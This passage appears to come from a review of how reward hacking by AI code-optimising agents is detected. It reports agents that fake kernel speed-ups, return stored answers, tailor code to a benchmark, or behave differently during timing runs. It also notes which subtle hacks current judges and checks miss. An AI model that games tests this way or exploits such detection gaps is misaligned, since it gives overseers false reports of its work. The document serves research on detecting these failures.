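Stronger checks usually combine several methods, because each method misses some hacks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares kernels with a faster baseline and tests them on hidden inputs. Two language models then read the code of the winning kernels and classify each as legitimate, one of three kinds of hack, or uncertain. *PerfAgent* used two detectors. The first looks for programs that behave differently during timing runs than during correctness tests, but it missed common tricks when used alone. The second, a language-model judge, caught more of those tricks, though the first was still useful for the trick it was built to find.

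Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time the hardware could take to do each job. Their score is 0.5 for matching a baseline and 1 for reaching that minimum. If the minimum is right, any faster result must be false. This catches the absurd speed-ups, but a kernel that skips a tenth of the work and still takes much longer than the minimum would look plausible.

Asking the agent to review its own work is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, having agents pause to consider whether an improvement was real lowered the rate of hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently reduce hacking on algorithm problems, and in some settings it made hacking more common.

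People don't always agree on what counts as gaming. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that worked out how the benchmark exercised a program and tailored the code to those conditions. Engineers do something similar, without objection, when they tune software for a customer's actual data. The paper proposes replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether the speed-up survives. This check settles the question only if people can agree on what counts as equivalent, so the designer still has to decide what the program is for.

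### What the reports leave out

The Road Runner agent shows that an optimiser may learn to breach a floor if doing so increases its reward, but not how likely the same failure is in another system. Estimating that would require a count of the agents that could have breached a floor in the same way but didn't, and catalogues such as Krakovna and colleagues' (2020) collect only the failures.

Reported cases are also the ones that are easy to notice. A 1,000-fold speed-up is so implausible that somebody will look at the code, whereas a false gain of 10 per cent may go into use unexamined. Spectacular tricks are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases. The record also omits hazards that designers removed in advance, like the one in the insulin reward, because they caused no incident.

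Benchmark rates have a denominator, but they still depend on which tasks were chosen. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are hard to do honestly, and the task in the BlueDot post was chosen because it was easy to game. The judges also make mistakes. If 2 per cent of solutions are hacks and a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, most of the flagged solutions are honest. GSO's developers checked hundreds of flagged solutions, which helps to remove false positives but can't reveal the hacks the judge missed.

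An averaged floor explains none of these incidents, although theory predicts that it should cause trouble. Such cases may be missing because they are harder to recognise. When an agent dies for points or returns stored answers, somebody can see that the score doesn't match the behaviour. But a controller can overheat one room in ten and still meet an average limit, so an operator who finds the overheated room will probably record a breakdown rather than a gamed constraint.
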